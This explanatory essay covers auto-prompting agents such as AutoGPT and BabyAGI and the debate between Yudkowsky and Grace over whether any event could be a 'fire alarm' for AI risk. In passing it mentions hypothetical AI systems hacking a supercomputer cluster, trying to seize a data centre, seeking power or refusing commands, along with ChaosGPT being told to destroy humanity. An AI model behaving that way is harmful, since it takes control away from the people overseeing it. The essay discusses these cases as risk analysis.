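# What would count as a fire alarm for AI risk, and whether auto-prompting agents were one

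## What auto-prompting agents are and what a fire alarm would be

An auto-prompting agent is a program that has a language model repeatedly write its own next instructions until it meets a user's goal or the run stops. Two free programs that do this, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, spread within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. They made some people nervous. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2023) wrote an article titled *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked "How worried should we be?" in *On AutoGPT*. On LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI risk, the person who opened the thread *Auto-GPT* was unsure whether the program itself was dangerous, but thought it made it more likely that someone would stumble onto something that was. Both the blog post and the thread mentioned "fire alarms", an AI safety term for events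 that would make it acceptable to openly treat dangerous AI as near and to act on it.

### Where the two programs came from

A language model is a program trained on vast quantities of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it produces a continuation and then stops. It carries nothing over from one request to the next unless someone puts the earlier text into the new prompt. GPT-4 continued text well enough to serve as a capable assistant, though Fortune (2023) reported on the day of its release that it still tended to invent facts and present them as true.

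Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, got the idea for BabyAGI from watching HustleGPT, a craze in which people asked ChatGPT to be their business co-founder and then did what it told them. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he recalled asking himself whether you could "just remove the person from that equation". He gave himself a weekend to prototype an automatic startup founder and based its design on his own working day. He starts at the top of his to-do list and works down it, adds tasks as they come up, and occasionally reorders the list.

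The version he published had 105 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines. A friend came up with the name, which alludes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The project's page, *babyagi*, says its author "does not mean to imply that this is AGI".

Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer based in Edinburgh, created AutoGPT (at first spelled Auto-GPT). According to Kahn, he uploaded it on 30 March to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. VentureBeat reported in April 2023 that Richards went first and that Nakajima's viral tweet followed on 26 March, but Nakajima's page dates his original agent to 28 March. These dates can't all be right, but they show that both men had made something public about two weeks after GPT-4 came out.

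AutoGPT could search the web, open sites, and read and write files, while Nakajima's original BabyAGI only produced text. Many of the people excited about the two programs overlooked this difference. When asked to start a company, BabyAGI wrote about business models, hiring and competitors. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a popular toolkit for such programs, describes it as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Other developers soon gave it real tools, so by mid-April the name "BabyAGI" could mean a program that acted or one that only wrote text.

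### How the loop works

An agent program's base model is the language model it calls (researchers also use "base model" for a model that has not had its final training). The ordinary code around the base model is the scaffold. BabyAGI's scaffold is short enough to describe in full, and with a tool added at the third step, the description roughly fits AutoGPT too.

1. The user types in a goal, and the base model breaks it down into a list of tasks.
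2. The scaffold takes the task at the top of the list. It writes a prompt containing the goal, the task and any relevant notes from earlier turns, and sends this to the base model.
3. The base model writes an answer. In a program with tools, the answer may be a command such as a web search, which the scaffold runs.
4. The scaffold stores the result in an outside memory. BabyAGI used Pinecone, a database that looks up stored passages by likeness of meaning, so that a later prompt can include the notes closest to its task.
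5. A second prompt gives the base model the goal, the latest result and the current list, and asks for any new tasks that follow.
6. A third prompt asks it to put the list in a new order of priority. The scaffold then goes back to the second step.

In BabyAGI's code, the parts of this cycle are called the execution agent, the task creation agent and the prioritization agent. Each "agent" is a prompt, and all three go to the same model. Nakajima described it as "three prompts looped around" an instruction to keep going. The loop has no built-in end, which is why his page warns users about the bill.

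AutoGPT's prompts ask the base model for some explanation with each command. Corin (2023) gave the program some investment goals and logged the run in *Auto-GPT*. In the first turn, under the heading "thoughts", the model wrote that it needed to know the current state of the financial market and would begin with a Google search. It then gave a justification under the heading "reasoning". The model generates the text under these headings by the same process as the rest of its output, though the headings make it look like a record of a mind at work. The text is useful because it goes back into later prompts and lets a user who is watching see where the run is heading.

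### One goal through three turns

Market research was among the first tasks people gave auto-prompting agents. AI Marketing School's *How To Use Autonomous AI Agents for Marketing* describes how a user, Sully Omarr, had AutoGPT study the market for waterproof shoes. The agent browsed for reviews of the top five brands, wrote questions for itself about the pros and cons of each shoe, and set up a sub-agent to analyse websites. It also decided, without Omarr's help, which reviews were likely to be fake, and then produced a detailed report.

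Suppose someone else gives an agent the same goal, and the run goes slightly wrong at the start.

In the first turn, the top task is to find the five leading brands. The agent runs a web search and first opens a shoe shop's buyer's guide, which ranks the shop's own brand, call it Drywell, first. The base model copies the five names in that order, and the scaffold stores the note "Leading brands: Drywell, followed by four others." Given this result, the model adds the task of collecting customer reviews for each of the five, and the scaffold moves it to the top of the list.

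The second turn begins with that task. The scaffold finds the note about leading brands in its memory and pastes it into the prompt. The note doesn't include the source of the ranking. A search for Drywell reviews leads mostly to the shop's own site, where the reviews are glowing. The base model has to classify them as real or fake, and it classifies them as real because the prompt describes Drywell as the market leader. The scaffold then stores a second note, which records a high customer rating for Drywell. The model proposes a sensible next task, which is to explain why Drywell leads the market.

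By the third turn, the prompt contains two notes with the same conclusion and a task that presupposes it. The base model writes a fluent paragraph on Drywell's success. It may also invent a market share, because such paragraphs usually include one and these models are known to make up plausible facts. The paragraph goes into memory too, for use in the final report.

The agent's only error was at the first step, when it mistook an advertisement for a survey. Each later step was reasonable given what the prompt contained. The two notes seem to support each other independently, but both come from the same shop. A person might make the same error but would have a fair chance of remembering later that the ranking came from a shop's website, whereas the agent has only what the scaffold saved.

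Each turn of BabyAGI's cycle takes three calls to the base model, so three turns take nine. If the model handles each call correctly 95% of the time, and nothing later repairs a mistake, all nine come out right about 63% of the time. For a hundred calls, the chance is below 1%. Real runs do better than this, since many mistakes don't matter and the loop offers chances to fix the ones that do. For example, the base model could add a task to check the ranking against a second source, though whether it does so depends on the model itself.

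### What the scaffold adds, and what it leaves alone

The scaffold lets an agent keep working by using each answer to start the next request, whereas a chatbot answers and waits. Outside memory lets a run draw on more material than fits in one prompt. Tools let the agent act on the text it generates, and the list of tools grew quickly. SEP's *How Autonomous AI Agents Leverage Text Completion Capabilities* listed web browsing, reading and writing files, and running code among AutoGPT's tools.

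People also check less. In HustleGPT, a person decided whether to act on each suggestion and could reject a stupid one. AutoGPT kept some of this checking. According to its documentation, *Auto-GPT*, the agent stops after each action and the user types a letter to approve the next one. The user can also approve a batch of actions in advance, or switch to "continuous mode", which requires no approval. The documentation advises against that mode, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the agent might run forever or do things its user would not have authorised. Even approving each action separately has limits, since a user asked to approve the Drywell run's search for customer reviews would have had no reason to refuse.

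None of this improves the base model's judgement at any single step. In spring 2023 an agent built on GPT-4 could tell a fake review from a real one about as well as GPT-4 could, given the same text. A good scaffold can still get more out of the same ability by giving the model better text or having it recheck its work. Zvi expected the following months of tinkering to show which failures came from crude scaffolding and which from the model itself. Nobody could predict the answer with confidence in April 2023, and much of the disagreement about these programs was over that question.

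A scaffolded agent also depends on whoever runs its base model. AutoGPT sent its prompts to OpenAI over the internet, and its users paid for each call. One commenter in the *Auto-GPT* thread found some comfort in this, since OpenAI could stop a misbehaving agent by cutting off its access. But BabyAGI's page already explained how to use the program with Llama, a model that people could run on their own computers, where no company could cut off access.

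### Fire alarm, smoke and warning shot

People use terms for warnings loosely, which causes confusion. The same commenter did not want a disaster, but suggested that agents of this type were more likely than others to cause a "fire alarm-y disaster" that somebody would contain in time, such as an agent hacking into a supercomputer cluster before OpenAI shut it down. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, from AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, would classify that differently, because it defines fire alarms by what AI can do and says they don't typically involve damage or misbehaviour.

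A fire alarm, in the sense most relevant here, is an event that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is now acceptable. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. When the bell rings in an office building, everybody hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks silly walking to the stairs. AISafety.info suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could be a fire alarm for AI if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal-level results at the 2025 olympiad, but, as AISafety.info notes, there was no such agreement, and the results did not act as a fire alarm.

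Smoke is evidence of danger that people can still reasonably dispute. Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, proposed that the ultimate test for an agent is to make money. If an agent earned more than it cost to run, some people would see a system that could go on to gather resources and power. Others would reasonably ask how much direction it had needed at the start and whether its method would keep working. Zvi, who raised these questions himself, also asked whether anyone would say in advance that such a result would make them worry. If enough people said so publicly, the same result would begin to work as a fire alarm.

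A warning shot is an incident in which an AI system causes or attempts real but recoverable harm. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of an AI that tries to take over a data centre, but people stop it before it does much damage. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for global catastrophes that raise concern about worse ones, which would exclude the data centre example. The essayist Gwern objects to the whole notion, arguing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since one person may see a warning shot where another sees a minor bug with an easy patch. That objection has force against any definition that requires people to become alarmed, but less against one based only on what the system did or tried to do, though even then people may disagree about whether an attempt was real.

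### Two questions

Whether an event is evidence of danger is a separate question from whether it makes acting acceptable. An office fire bell is poor evidence of fire, since the cause is usually a drill or burnt toast, yet people leave the building when it rings. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the essay that brought the term into AI safety, observes that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence, but people may well sit and watch it.

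An incident can do great harm without leading to effective action. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Societies then took surprisingly few of the available precautions against another pandemic. The post lists conditions that an incident must meet before it leads to effective action on AI, and several of them have little to do with how much the incident reveals. For instance, it should be sudden and make a strong impression. People must also attribute it to AI, though it isn't critical that AI was actually responsible.

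So AutoGPT's harmlessness doesn't show that it wasn't a fire alarm, and the attention it got doesn't show that danger was near. In 2023 people often made one of these two inferences. A commenter in the *Auto-GPT* thread avoided both when discussing ChaosGPT, a version of the program that a user had told to destroy humanity. The commenter thought the model was far too dumb to succeed, but that showing how easily anyone could build a machine that tried might greatly increase public concern. By contrast, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed that April, saw a large bill from OpenAI as the most immediate risk. He thought agents might prove much more powerful than the models they were built on and could easily imagine them becoming hard to control, and he recommended "careful assessment".

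## Whether any event could serve as a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in his 2017 essay that no event short of AGI itself could be a fire alarm. If he was right, auto-prompting agents could not have been one. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) advertised the essay with its closing lines, in which he writes that people who put off acting will start, at best, when it is "too late to help much". Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replied that hardly any danger, including fire, has a fire alarm, and that people often respond to dangers without one.

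In 2017, people sometimes said that AGI was too distant for useful safety work, and that the time to start would be when it was nearer. Yudkowsky attacked this plan by asking how they would know when that time had come. He also borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers spotted an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day.

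### The room with smoke in it

The argument starts from an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three students with no actors. In five of these groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

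If each student in a group of three had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, as a student alone did, all three would stay silent in 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 of the groups, which is under 2%. More than 60% of the groups stayed silent. There were only eight groups, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Of the 24 students in these groups, only one reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and only three ever did.

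The groups of real students also matter more than the trials with actors. As Grace points out, people normally treat one another's behaviour as information, so a student who sees two calm companions has some reason to think that nothing is wrong. But three students who all know nothing give each other no such reason, since each stayed calm only because the others looked calm.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, and sees only calm people. Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that other people's calm changes how a person interprets the smoke. The students who had stayed put told them afterwards that it hadn't been a fire. They suggested it was steam, vapour from the air conditioning or artificial smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make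 them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. These reports don't support embarrassment as the explanation, but they don't rule it out, since people are often poor judges of their own motives.

Another experiment by the same pair is harder to explain by embarrassment. Each participant heard someone in another room having what sounded like a severe epileptic fit. Participants who thought they alone could hear it reacted, on average, in less than a third of the time taken by those who thought four others were also listening. The listeners could not see one another, so nobody would have looked foolish. *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, names a second cause that fits better: diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will go first. An alarm that removed all embarrassment would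 not remove this second cause.

### How weak evidence can empty a building

Yudkowsky can't recall ever leaving a building for a fire bell and finding a fire. If people in a smoky room hesitate because they doubt there is a fire, they should hesitate even more at a bell, which is weaker evidence than smoke. But in his experience, people get up and leave when a bell rings. He concludes that the people in the smoky room feel uncertain because they worry about what the others believe, though they mistake this for doubt about the fire.

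Common knowledge is supposed to remove that worry when ordinary knowledge can't. Suppose two colleagues, Ann and Ben, have both noticed smoke, and each will leave only if the other will. At first neither knows what the other thinks, so both stay. Then Ann learns that Ben is worried, but Ben still believes that Ann is calm. Ben stays because he expects Ann to stay. Ann can work this out, so she stays too, even though she knows they both want to leave. Telling Ben privately that Ann is worried doesn't solve the problem, because Ann won't know that he knows and will still expect him to stay. When a fire bell rings, both hear it, each knows that the other hears it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Both also learned at school that people leave when the bell rings, so each can expect the other to go.

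Yudkowsky proposes a test of whether readers are in Ann's position about AI. They first imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and notice whether this feels like enough to act on. They then imagine that everyone else on Earth believes the same and agrees on the right policy. If the second case feels very different, something other than the number of years was making them hesitate.

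### Why AI would have no bell

Yudkowsky doesn't deny that there will be warning signs. He claims that people will always be able to argue about them, so they will never be able to tell from a sign, as they can from a fire alarm, that everyone else has reached the same conclusion.

He begins with how badly experts have judged the timing of inventions, including their own. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later, and four years after that some respected intellectuals were still saying that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. A person who can't see how to do something will call it distant, but not seeing how feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

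Two cases don't show how often experts get this wrong, especially since Yudkowsky chose them because the experts were wrong. The history of fission also includes the physicist Leo Szilard, who took the danger seriously enough in the summer of 1939 to help write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt. But an outsider waiting for an alarm in 1939 could have heard from both physicists and had no good way to tell which of them was right.

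The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, but most people, including most experts, judge it by what they know themselves. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi no longer had doubts about it, because he was building it. Physicists outside the project probably thought nuclear energy was decades off while the reaction was going on in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

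Sarah, a commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* who worked on applications of AI, thought this proved too little. She agreed that a secret project could always be far ahead, but replied that the absence of evidence for one is still weak evidence that there isn't one. When she read new research papers, about half surprised her by how much AI could do and about half by how little. She wouldn't have expected that mixture if hidden work were much more advanced than published work. This is a reasonable answer to the most alarming version of the claim, but it doesn't help people who can't follow even the published work, and they are most of the people who would have to react to an alarm.

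AI researchers also used to say that AGI must be distant because getting results from current systems was so laborious. Yudkowsky thinks this wrongly judges future difficulty by present tools. He asked people on Twitter how far back he would have to go for one graduate student, working for a week with modern tools, to match anything the whole field could do with neural networks at the time. The most common answer was five years. He compares the researchers with Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists had to split atoms by hand. People at the front of a field work on what is only just possible, so their work will feel hard however close they are to their goal.

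Yudkowsky doubted that confident forecasts had much thought behind them. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result was 50 to 60%. A few months later there was a big advance on Winograd schemas, and a paper from around that time reached 70%. This didn't refute the prediction, but Yudkowsky cared more about the silence, because he thought people who could say what would be impossible in ten years should have a list ready of what would be impossible in two.

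Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a survey of 352 researchers that Grace ran with colleagues. Researchers asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave a combined forecast that reached 50% after 121 years. A random subset was asked about every task instead, and their forecast reached 50% after 44 years. He reads the gap as a sign that people were giving socially desirable numbers. Another explanation, raised in the comments, is that the group with the longer forecast may have pushed the final date out to stay consistent with their earlier answers. They had first given dates for four particular occupations, and then for one that they expected machines to take over especially late. This explanation is more innocent, but if it is right, the forecasts are just as unreliable.

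### The first feats are the easy ones

Perhaps his best argument is about which signs appear first. Suppose people believe ten tasks are equally hard for a machine, and they are wrong about some of them. The task a machine does first will tend to be the one whose difficulty people overestimated most. So the first impressive result in any period is more likely than the others to rest on a shortcut, and people will learn less about machines from it, and more about the task, than they expected when they chose it as a sign.

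Chess is the standard example. According to AISafety.info, Edgar Allan Poe believed no pure machine could cope with the game's complexities. He was discussing the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and was right that it wasn't a pure machine. Later, some people thought a computer champion would require real progress towards general intelligence. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything else. This mainly showed that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence.

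Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, more seriously. It seemed to him that DeepMind had applied fairly general techniques to Go, so he learned something about the techniques as well as the game. But he couldn't prove this to someone who preferred to conclude that Go, like chess, had been easier than people thought. He writes that if we could watch a thousand Earths, we might find that AGI reliably follows ten years after a computer wins at Go, but we have no such statistics because we have only one Earth.

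Such feats are still evidence under this argument, and they are stronger evidence when the method is general, when the same system does many unrelated things, and when people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. Experts can dispute how far a feat meets each of these conditions, which is enough to support Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no fire alarm. AISafety.info lists other feats that some people expected to announce AGI, such as passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has since achieved them, but people have not widely taken any of them as announcing AGI.

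Yudkowsky also collected the signs that leading researchers had, in effect, said would convince them that AGI was near: personally seeing how to build it with their current tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, or talking with an AI that seemed pretty smart. He expected each of these to happen only when AGI had more or less arrived, so he concluded that "there isn't going to be a fire alarm."

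He was wrong to place smart-seeming conversation at the very end. Chatbots that many people find pretty smart to talk to arrived in 2022 and 2023, and few of those people concluded that AGI was already here. The chatbots also had some of the social effect that he had ruled out. AISafety.info notes that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as having some characteristics of a fire alarm, since it raised public awareness and was followed by a significant increase in attention to AI safety. But people who had used the same chatbot still disagreed about how near AGI was, as his main claim implies they would.

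### A die that gives no warning

In the essay's comments, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, offered a small model of how a danger could approach without seeming any closer. Roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The chance on each roll is p = 1/20. Let E be the number of rolls that a person should expect to need. They must roll once, and with probability 1 − p they are then back where they started, so

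E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = 20.

After a hundred rolls of a twenty-sided die without a 1, the expected wait is still 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the 1 comes up. A forecaster who understands the die perfectly will therefore give the same estimate every time. The 1 is more likely than not to come within 14 rolls, since 0.95 to the fourteenth power is slightly under a half, but the average is higher because some waits are very long. Garrabrant thought people should spend time on this until they could see why nothing had gone wrong with the forecast. Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years may have been silly, but even a sensible estimate needn't have become shorter between 1901 and 1903.

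One commenter complained that people can study and influence AI, unlike a die, and that the comparison encourages them to sit back. Others replied that the comparison describes what a forecaster knows, not what anyone should do. If anything, it gives people a reason not to wait. The expected wait stays at twenty rolls until a 1 comes up, so someone who sees no reason to prepare at the start will never have a better reason before it happens.

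The model assumes that the chance of success is the same on every roll and that the forecaster knows what it is. The first assumption fails when each unsuccessful attempt rules out one of a limited number of possibilities. If someone deals cards one at a time from a pack of twenty that contains a single ace, it takes 10.5 cards on average to reach the ace. If the first ten cards don't include it, the average wait falls to 5.5 more cards, and anyone counting the cards can tell that the ace is getting closer. If success takes several visible steps, the expected wait also falls after each one. Someone who needs three 1s from the die expects to need 60 rolls at the start, 40 more after the first 1 and 20 more after the second.

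When the second assumption fails, the effect can be reversed. Suppose a forecaster thinks a die is equally likely to have 20 sides or 200. The expected wait for a 1 is 110 rolls. After 20 rolls without a 1, the probability that the die has 20 sides falls to about 28%, and the expected wait rises to about 149 rolls. If the die does have 20 sides, the forecaster has reasoned correctly and grown calmer, although the chance of a 1 on the next roll is still 1 in 20. Decades in which AI disappointed its backers could well have had this effect on people who lived through them.

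Sarah's comment gives a reason to think that AI is more like the pack of cards. She observed that performance on particular benchmarks usually rose in line with computing power, and so exponentially over time. People can extrapolate that kind of progress, unlike the rolls of a die. But a forecaster also needs to know how much performance would make a system dangerous, which is like knowing how many cards are in the pack, and a benchmark's trend line doesn't show that. Sarah also expected AGI to need new theoretical ideas as well as more computing power. She couldn't say how long those ideas would take, and a breakthrough of that sort might come suddenly, like rolling a 1.

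### What real alarms do

Grace says she forcefully agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with his account of fire alarms. She spends much of her reply on literal fire alarms. This matters for AI because, if real alarms don't work by creating common knowledge, the lack of an AI event that creates it is less of a catastrophe than Yudkowsky suggests.

People often ignore alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm also rang. A participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and many of them grew increasingly nervous. When a person in a vest told them to leave, they left quickly. Grace also collected recent tweets about ignored alarms in an airport, a hospital and a subway station. In one of them, men who were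 meeting representatives of the town's fire marshal hesitated when somebody interrupted to tell them to get out of the building.

Grace's most serious case is the 1979 fire in a Woolworths store in Manchester. Ten people died, all in the restaurant, while everyone else escaped from the eight-floor building. An evacuation expert said that customers who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms but felt they had time to finish eating. Grace isn't sure how well supported this explanation is. The tweets are weaker evidence still, since nobody tweets about an alarm that everyone obeyed, and in places with frequent drills, people who stay put may have learned that the bell means a drill. Still, Grace has enough failures to make common knowledge a doubtful explanation of why alarms work when they do, and her argument doesn't require that they usually fail.

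She then asks what a ringing bell could make common knowledge. The best candidate, she thinks, is that the risk is now high enough that people should leave. Yet people often go out grumbling that there's no fire, and this theory doesn't explain how everybody came to agree on the rule. The other candidates have problems too. Everyone knows that there usually isn't a fire, so the bell can't make it common knowledge that there is one. If people only learn together that the bell is ringing, each person still has to judge how seriously to take it, and risks looking timid again. The bell might signal some small probability of fire, say 1%, but hardly anyone knows what the probability is.

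Her last, more general objection is that alarms sometimes fail to get people out, so nobody who hears one can be certain that the others regard it as a reason to leave. Common knowledge requires that certainty. Taken strictly, this argument would prove that hardly anything is common knowledge, including which side of the road to drive on. Yudkowsky could reply that an alarm only has to make everyone fairly confident that everyone else is fairly confident, which is enough to get Ann and Ben out of the building. But this weaker condition comes in degrees, and accepting that would make it harder for him to insist on a sharp line between alarms and everything else.

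Grace thinks real fire alarms work through several mechanisms. She suspects that much of their value comes simply from waking people up or alerting those who haven't yet noticed a fire. Two other mechanisms are more relevant to AI.

An alarm can provide an excuse. When Grace smells smoke at home and looks for a fire, people tend to think she is being foolish. If an alarm went off, the same search would seem reasonable because it would no longer rest on her own judgement. She compares this to buying from IBM or hiring McKinsey. The excuse needn't be evidence. Someone whose frail mother insists on going outside at the first whiff of smoke can leave without looking scared. For AI, people can point to something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or to a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Such evidence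 can help some people more than others, and it doesn't have to reach everybody at once.

An alarm can also be an instruction. Grace has seen people leave promptly in schools and student dormitories, where an authority has decided that they must and anyone who stays will have to argue with the university police. The people who wrote the rule did so long before there was any smoke, so nobody could accuse them of panicking. In 2017, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the related point that smoke is public too, but schools drill children to respond to bells. On this account, an institution could build an AI fire alarm by choosing a measurable threshold in advance and attaching a required precaution to it. Grace recommends that people try. The alarm might be badly calibrated, like dormitory alarms that go off when someone burns toast, but she thinks random caution may be better than consistently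 too little caution.

Grace suggests that Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was. Hawking took responsibility for a judgement that other people could then repeat, whereas after AlphaGo everyone still had to make the judgement for themselves.

### Worry without a decisive moment

Grace gives several cases from the last century in which people acted on a slow danger without a fire alarm, though she offers them tentatively and after quick research. If these cases hold up, people don't always need a fire alarm before they can act.

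In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the idea that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were depleting the ozone layer. Several countries then banned some uses of CFCs. The report comes closest to a fire alarm in this case, but it existed because a smaller number of people were already worried and had looked for evidence. A few scientists also became uneasy about certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Their concern led to the 1975 Asilomar conference on safety, though other scientists opposed them to the end. Climate change has had many supposed alarms, from Californian wildfires to Greta Thunberg's speeches, but Grace doesn't know of one that settled the matter.

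She also considers the bombing of Hiroshima. People may all agree that something terrible is happening without agreeing on how to respond. Hiroshima seems as clear an alarm as there could be, but Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

These cases are convincing evidence that concern can grow, and lead to real restrictions, without one moment that makes it respectable. They are weaker evidence that it grows fast enough. The scientists worried about recombinant DNA could pause their own experiments with fairly little sacrifice. Governments agreed on a global ozone treaty only in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and that discovery may have worked like an alarm. People have known about climate change for decades, and the planet is still warming.

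Grace also describes how worry spreads. Someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. If another person says yes, the next remark can be a little more serious, but if people respond with a joke, the matter drops. Grace was once in a square in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They joked about it and changed the subject, but she kept worrying and looked it up on her phone where the others wouldn't notice. When one person does leave the building, it becomes easier for the next to follow, and in time those outside may form a group with its own loyalties and some contempt for those still indoors. Looking frightened is then less of a problem, because each group cares mainly about the approval of its own members.

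She doubts that fear of looking afraid is the main obstacle, even at the start. People find it just as hard to wear a cape in public or correct a professor's equation in front of a full lecture hall, though neither would make them look afraid. The obstacle seems to be a broader reluctance to stand out from a group. If she is right, having a single companion would help a great deal, and so would discussing a danger in twos and threes before raising it with a crowd.

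### Rare alarms and the cost of not having them

A commenter on Grace's essay accepted nearly all of this but thought Yudkowsky's argument still held. Creating common knowledge takes money and effort. Somebody had to invent the fire alarm, install it and teach people what it meant, so nobody should expect to find one where no one has done that work. That explains why natural alarms are rare, but it doesn't show that people do well without them. The commenter's examples suggest they often do badly: the response to COVID-19, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl meltdown, and global warming.

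Grace had conceded some of this in advance. She wrote that the usual back-and-forth by which groups become concerned doesn't look "obviously up to the challenge", and in a footnote about AI she suspected that the moment for coordinated action would come too late. So she and Yudkowsky agree about the danger more than they first appear to. They disagree about whether the ordinary process is worth repairing. He tells people to ignore it and act on their own judgement now, while she thinks they should read the signs they have, correct for a bias towards calm, and make it easier for others to speak up.

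Neither an alarm nor a healthier conversation would remove a further difficulty, which is that a company that slows down its AI work bears the cost itself, while everyone shares in the added safety. A person who leaves a burning building saves themselves, whatever the others do. Researchers studied bystanders using a game, described by the British Psychological Society, that has the same structure as the company's choice. Each player rents a market stall and earns $1 a day. Sometimes the manager needs help from one merchant, who loses half a day's earnings by giving it. If nobody helps, every merchant pays a fine of $1. In one version, a loudspeaker announces the manager's request, so every merchant knows about it and knows that the others do too.

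The loudspeaker is a perfect alarm, but each merchant would still prefer that somebody else help. Suppose they can't talk to each other and all choose to help with the same probability. Helping costs 50 cents, while holding back costs $1 if nobody else helps, so the two choices are equally good when there is a 50% chance that nobody else helps. With two merchants, each therefore helps half the time, and the manager gets no help 25% of the time. With five, each helps only about 16% of the time, and the manager gets no help about 42% of the time. Game theory predicts this for players who care only about money, and real people are often more generous. But the example shows how everyone could agree openly and without embarrassment that a danger was real, and still do less about it as the number of parties grew.

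### What each view predicts

Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace expects a fire alarm before AGI. They disagree about how people will respond as evidence of danger grows, and later events can test their predictions about this.

If Yudkowsky is right, some respected people will explain why each striking result doesn't count, and most observers will feel about as uncertain as before, until very near the end. People who promised to act when AI reached some level will name a higher one when it does. He compares them to the MIRI supporters who planned to donate "next year" and quite often had the same plan a year later. He allows that there may be a general panic, but expects it to be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film and focused on something trivial. The clearest refutation would be an event short of AGI after which laboratories, governments and the public openly treated AGI as near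 and acted accordingly. Concern that rose steadily with AI's capabilities would also count against him, though less heavily.

If Grace is right, concern should rise unevenly, with each person who speaks up making it easier for the next. A warning from an eminent person or a rule from an institution should move more people than a technical result that is equally good evidence. We should also expect opposing camps to form, and precautions written down in a calm period to survive better than those people have to argue for in the moment. It would count against her view if evidence mounted for years while concern stayed flat, or if every scare faded and left people no more willing to act than before.

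The commenter's rejoinder leads to a third prediction, that people will worry more, roughly as Grace expects, while joint action that requires sacrifice falls further behind. Polls would show rising worry under both this prediction and Grace's view. Telling them apart requires checking whether companies and governments gave up something they wanted, such as a product launch or a lead over a rival, while the danger was still open to dispute.

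## What would count as evidence of dangerous capability

Yudkowsky claims that people can dispute every sign, so an obvious remedy is to argue about what a sign would mean before it appears. People who have said publicly what would change their minds will find it awkward to explain it away when it happens. The futurist David Wood recommended this in *Agreement on AGI canary signals?* (2023), three months after GPT-4 came out. In his view, people who choose a signal are saying that they don't expect it but will rethink if it comes, and people too confident to choose one are probably making a big mistake.

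Wood also asked people in a survey which signs they could agree would show that an AI was about to escape human control catastrophically. The answers had little in common. Several people named an AI refusing commands or seeking power. One named hallucination and thought ChatGPT was already out of control, and another had given up on the Turing test because of recent progress. A reader then remarked that almost everything on the list had already happened. So besides collecting signs, people need a way to tell which ones are useful.

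### How far a sign should change a belief

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely danger seemed before the sign appeared, and the posterior odds are how likely it should seem afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the sign is if danger is near than if it isn't.

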